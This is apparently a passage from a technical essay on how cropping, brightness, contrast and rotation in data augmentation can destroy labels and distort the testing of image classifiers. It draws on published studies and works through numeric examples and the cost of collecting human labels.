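Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, examined which wrong answers the networks gave and found that most confusions were between closely related classes, such as "violin" and "cello", or between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Only about 10% involved unrelated classes.

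Part of the harm came from the test labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if several would be correct. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every correct label, the number of classes that lost more than four percentage points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37. The most striking example from the earlier study, "barn spider", was largely a labelling problem, because its accuracy was now highest with the strongest cropping.

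A transformation may also lower accuracy on a different class from the one whose images lost their label. If a crop of a car shows only a wheel but keeps the label "car", the network learns to classify wheels as cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. This may explain why Balestriero and colleagues did not solve the problem by leaving the harmed classes uncropped.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried both approaches on the 50 worst-affected classes. With standard cropping, average accuracy on these classes was 53.9%, and exempting them from cropping lowered it to 43.0%. Adjusting the cropping for the 50 classes that had attracted the most additional wrong answers raised accuracy on the worst-affected classes to 56.3% and lowered the average over all classes by only 0.1 points. A tester should likewise tighten the cropping limit for cars and not for wheels.

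Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found large differences between classes on Fashion-MNIST too. Accuracy on sandals was highest when the crop removed 36% of the height and width. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% at a 10% crop and was close to zero at 43%. They attribute this to lost labels. But they cropped every training image to the same size and tested on whole images, so the network may have failed partly because it had never seen a whole coat. Balestriero and colleagues mixed small crops with nearly complete images, which largely avoids this problem.

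### Two safe changes that erase an object

A limit for one transformation may fail when a tester adds another. Suppose an object has a pixel value of 180, its background has a value of 140, and any value above the maximum of 255 becomes 255. Multiplying all values by 1.4 to raise the contrast gives 252 and 196, while adding 100 to brighten the image gives 255 and 240. Doing both gives 255 for the object and the background, so the object is no longer visible.

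| Change | Object | Background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 140 | 40 |
| Contrast × 1.4 | 252 | 196 | 56 |
| Brightness + 100 | 255 | 240 | 15 |
| Contrast, then brightness | 255 | 255 | 0 |

The extra contrast alone makes the object easier to see, and the extra brightness alone leaves it faint. Applied together, in either order, they erase it. Both settings are within the ranges that Tian and colleagues used for DeepTest.

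With these settings, every pixel that started at 111 or more turns white, but an object in a darker scene can stay visible. If the object starts at 80 and the background at 40, they end at 212 and 156, so the difference grows from 40 to 56. Therefore, no pair of settings is safe or unsafe for all images.

DeepTest searches for images that activate new parts of the network. It might well keep such a washed-out frame because the frame looks unlike the training frames.

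Geometric changes add up more predictably. Six permitted rotations of 30 degrees in the same direction make a half turn, which changes a 6 into a 9. If each rotation is a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction, some cancel out, but the total after six steps exceeds 45 degrees about 30% of the time. DeepHunter's rule of one affine transformation per chain prevents rotations from adding up.

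There is little direct evidence on how combining transformations shifts the limits. Angelakis and Rass repeated their experiment without random mirroring and found that most classes tolerated slightly more cropping. For sandals, the best crop moved from 36% to 40%, one step on their scale, and each result is an average of only four runs. Mirroring a sandal leaves its label intact, so the experiment provides little evidence about combinations that destroy information.

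According to *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), aggressive augmentation can change an image's correct label and make a network overconfident. One response is to adjust the training label, for example by making it less certain as the distortion increases. That doesn't help much in a pass-or-fail test, which needs a definite expected output.

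### What the remedies cost

Setting separate limits for each class takes almost no work for mirroring and half turns, because someone can look at ten digits or a few dozen traffic signs and write down what each becomes. Gradual effects such as frost take far more work, because people have to label images at many strengths. Shen and colleagues needed about 5.55 hours of people's time for one kind of damage. If each of 16 classes needed as many labels for each of eight transformations, the total would be about 710 hours.

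Pooling the classes saves that work but can hide a class that fails early. Suppose people recognise 95% of the images in each of 16 classes, and frost then lowers one class to 45%. The average across classes falls by only about three points, which an experiment with 50 answers at each level of frost would usually miss.

Existing classifiers can show where human labels are most needed. A tester can run several of them on increasingly altered images, as Balestriero and colleagues did, and ask people to label images from the classes where accuracy falls first. The model under test should not be one of these classifiers, because its own weaknesses would then look like images that no longer match their labels. This method needs no new training, whereas Angelakis and Rass trained 112 networks, down from 1,860, for a method they present as economical.

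For combined changes, the tester should check the final image as well as each step. DeepHunter's pixel limits, with the values in MindArmour, would reject the image in which the object disappeared, because large areas changed by more than 51 levels. They would also reject the darker scene, where the object became clearer. But they can accept other images that have lost their object. If a program adds 100 to an object at 180 and a background at 160, both reach the maximum of 255. Subtracting 100 then leaves both at 155, so the object disappears even though no pixel has changed by more than 25 levels.

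Δv works better on the two contrast-and-brightness examples. With the simple single-band formula, it is 1 when the object disappears and 0 when its contrast increases. But the tester still needs a limit for the combination, and Hu and colleagues measured limits only for single transformations. Their eight transformations form 28 pairs, which would take about 155 hours to test at 5.55 hours each. A tester who knows where the object is can save time by measuring how much it still differs from its background and asking people only about the faint cases.

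Collecting new labels for each dataset is the most reliable remedy, but the amount of work is hard to predict. To reach the same accuracy, HiL-TV required human labels for a much larger share of the CIFAR-10 pairs than of the power-line pairs.

A tester can also take a published limit and check it on a small sample. If 60 images altered to just below the limit all keep their labels, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such images lose them. With three people spending 20 seconds each on every image, this takes a total of one hour of work per transformation. But if 5% of the images did lose their labels, a model with a 1% error rate would have about five false failures for every real one, so people would still have to check the failures near the limit.
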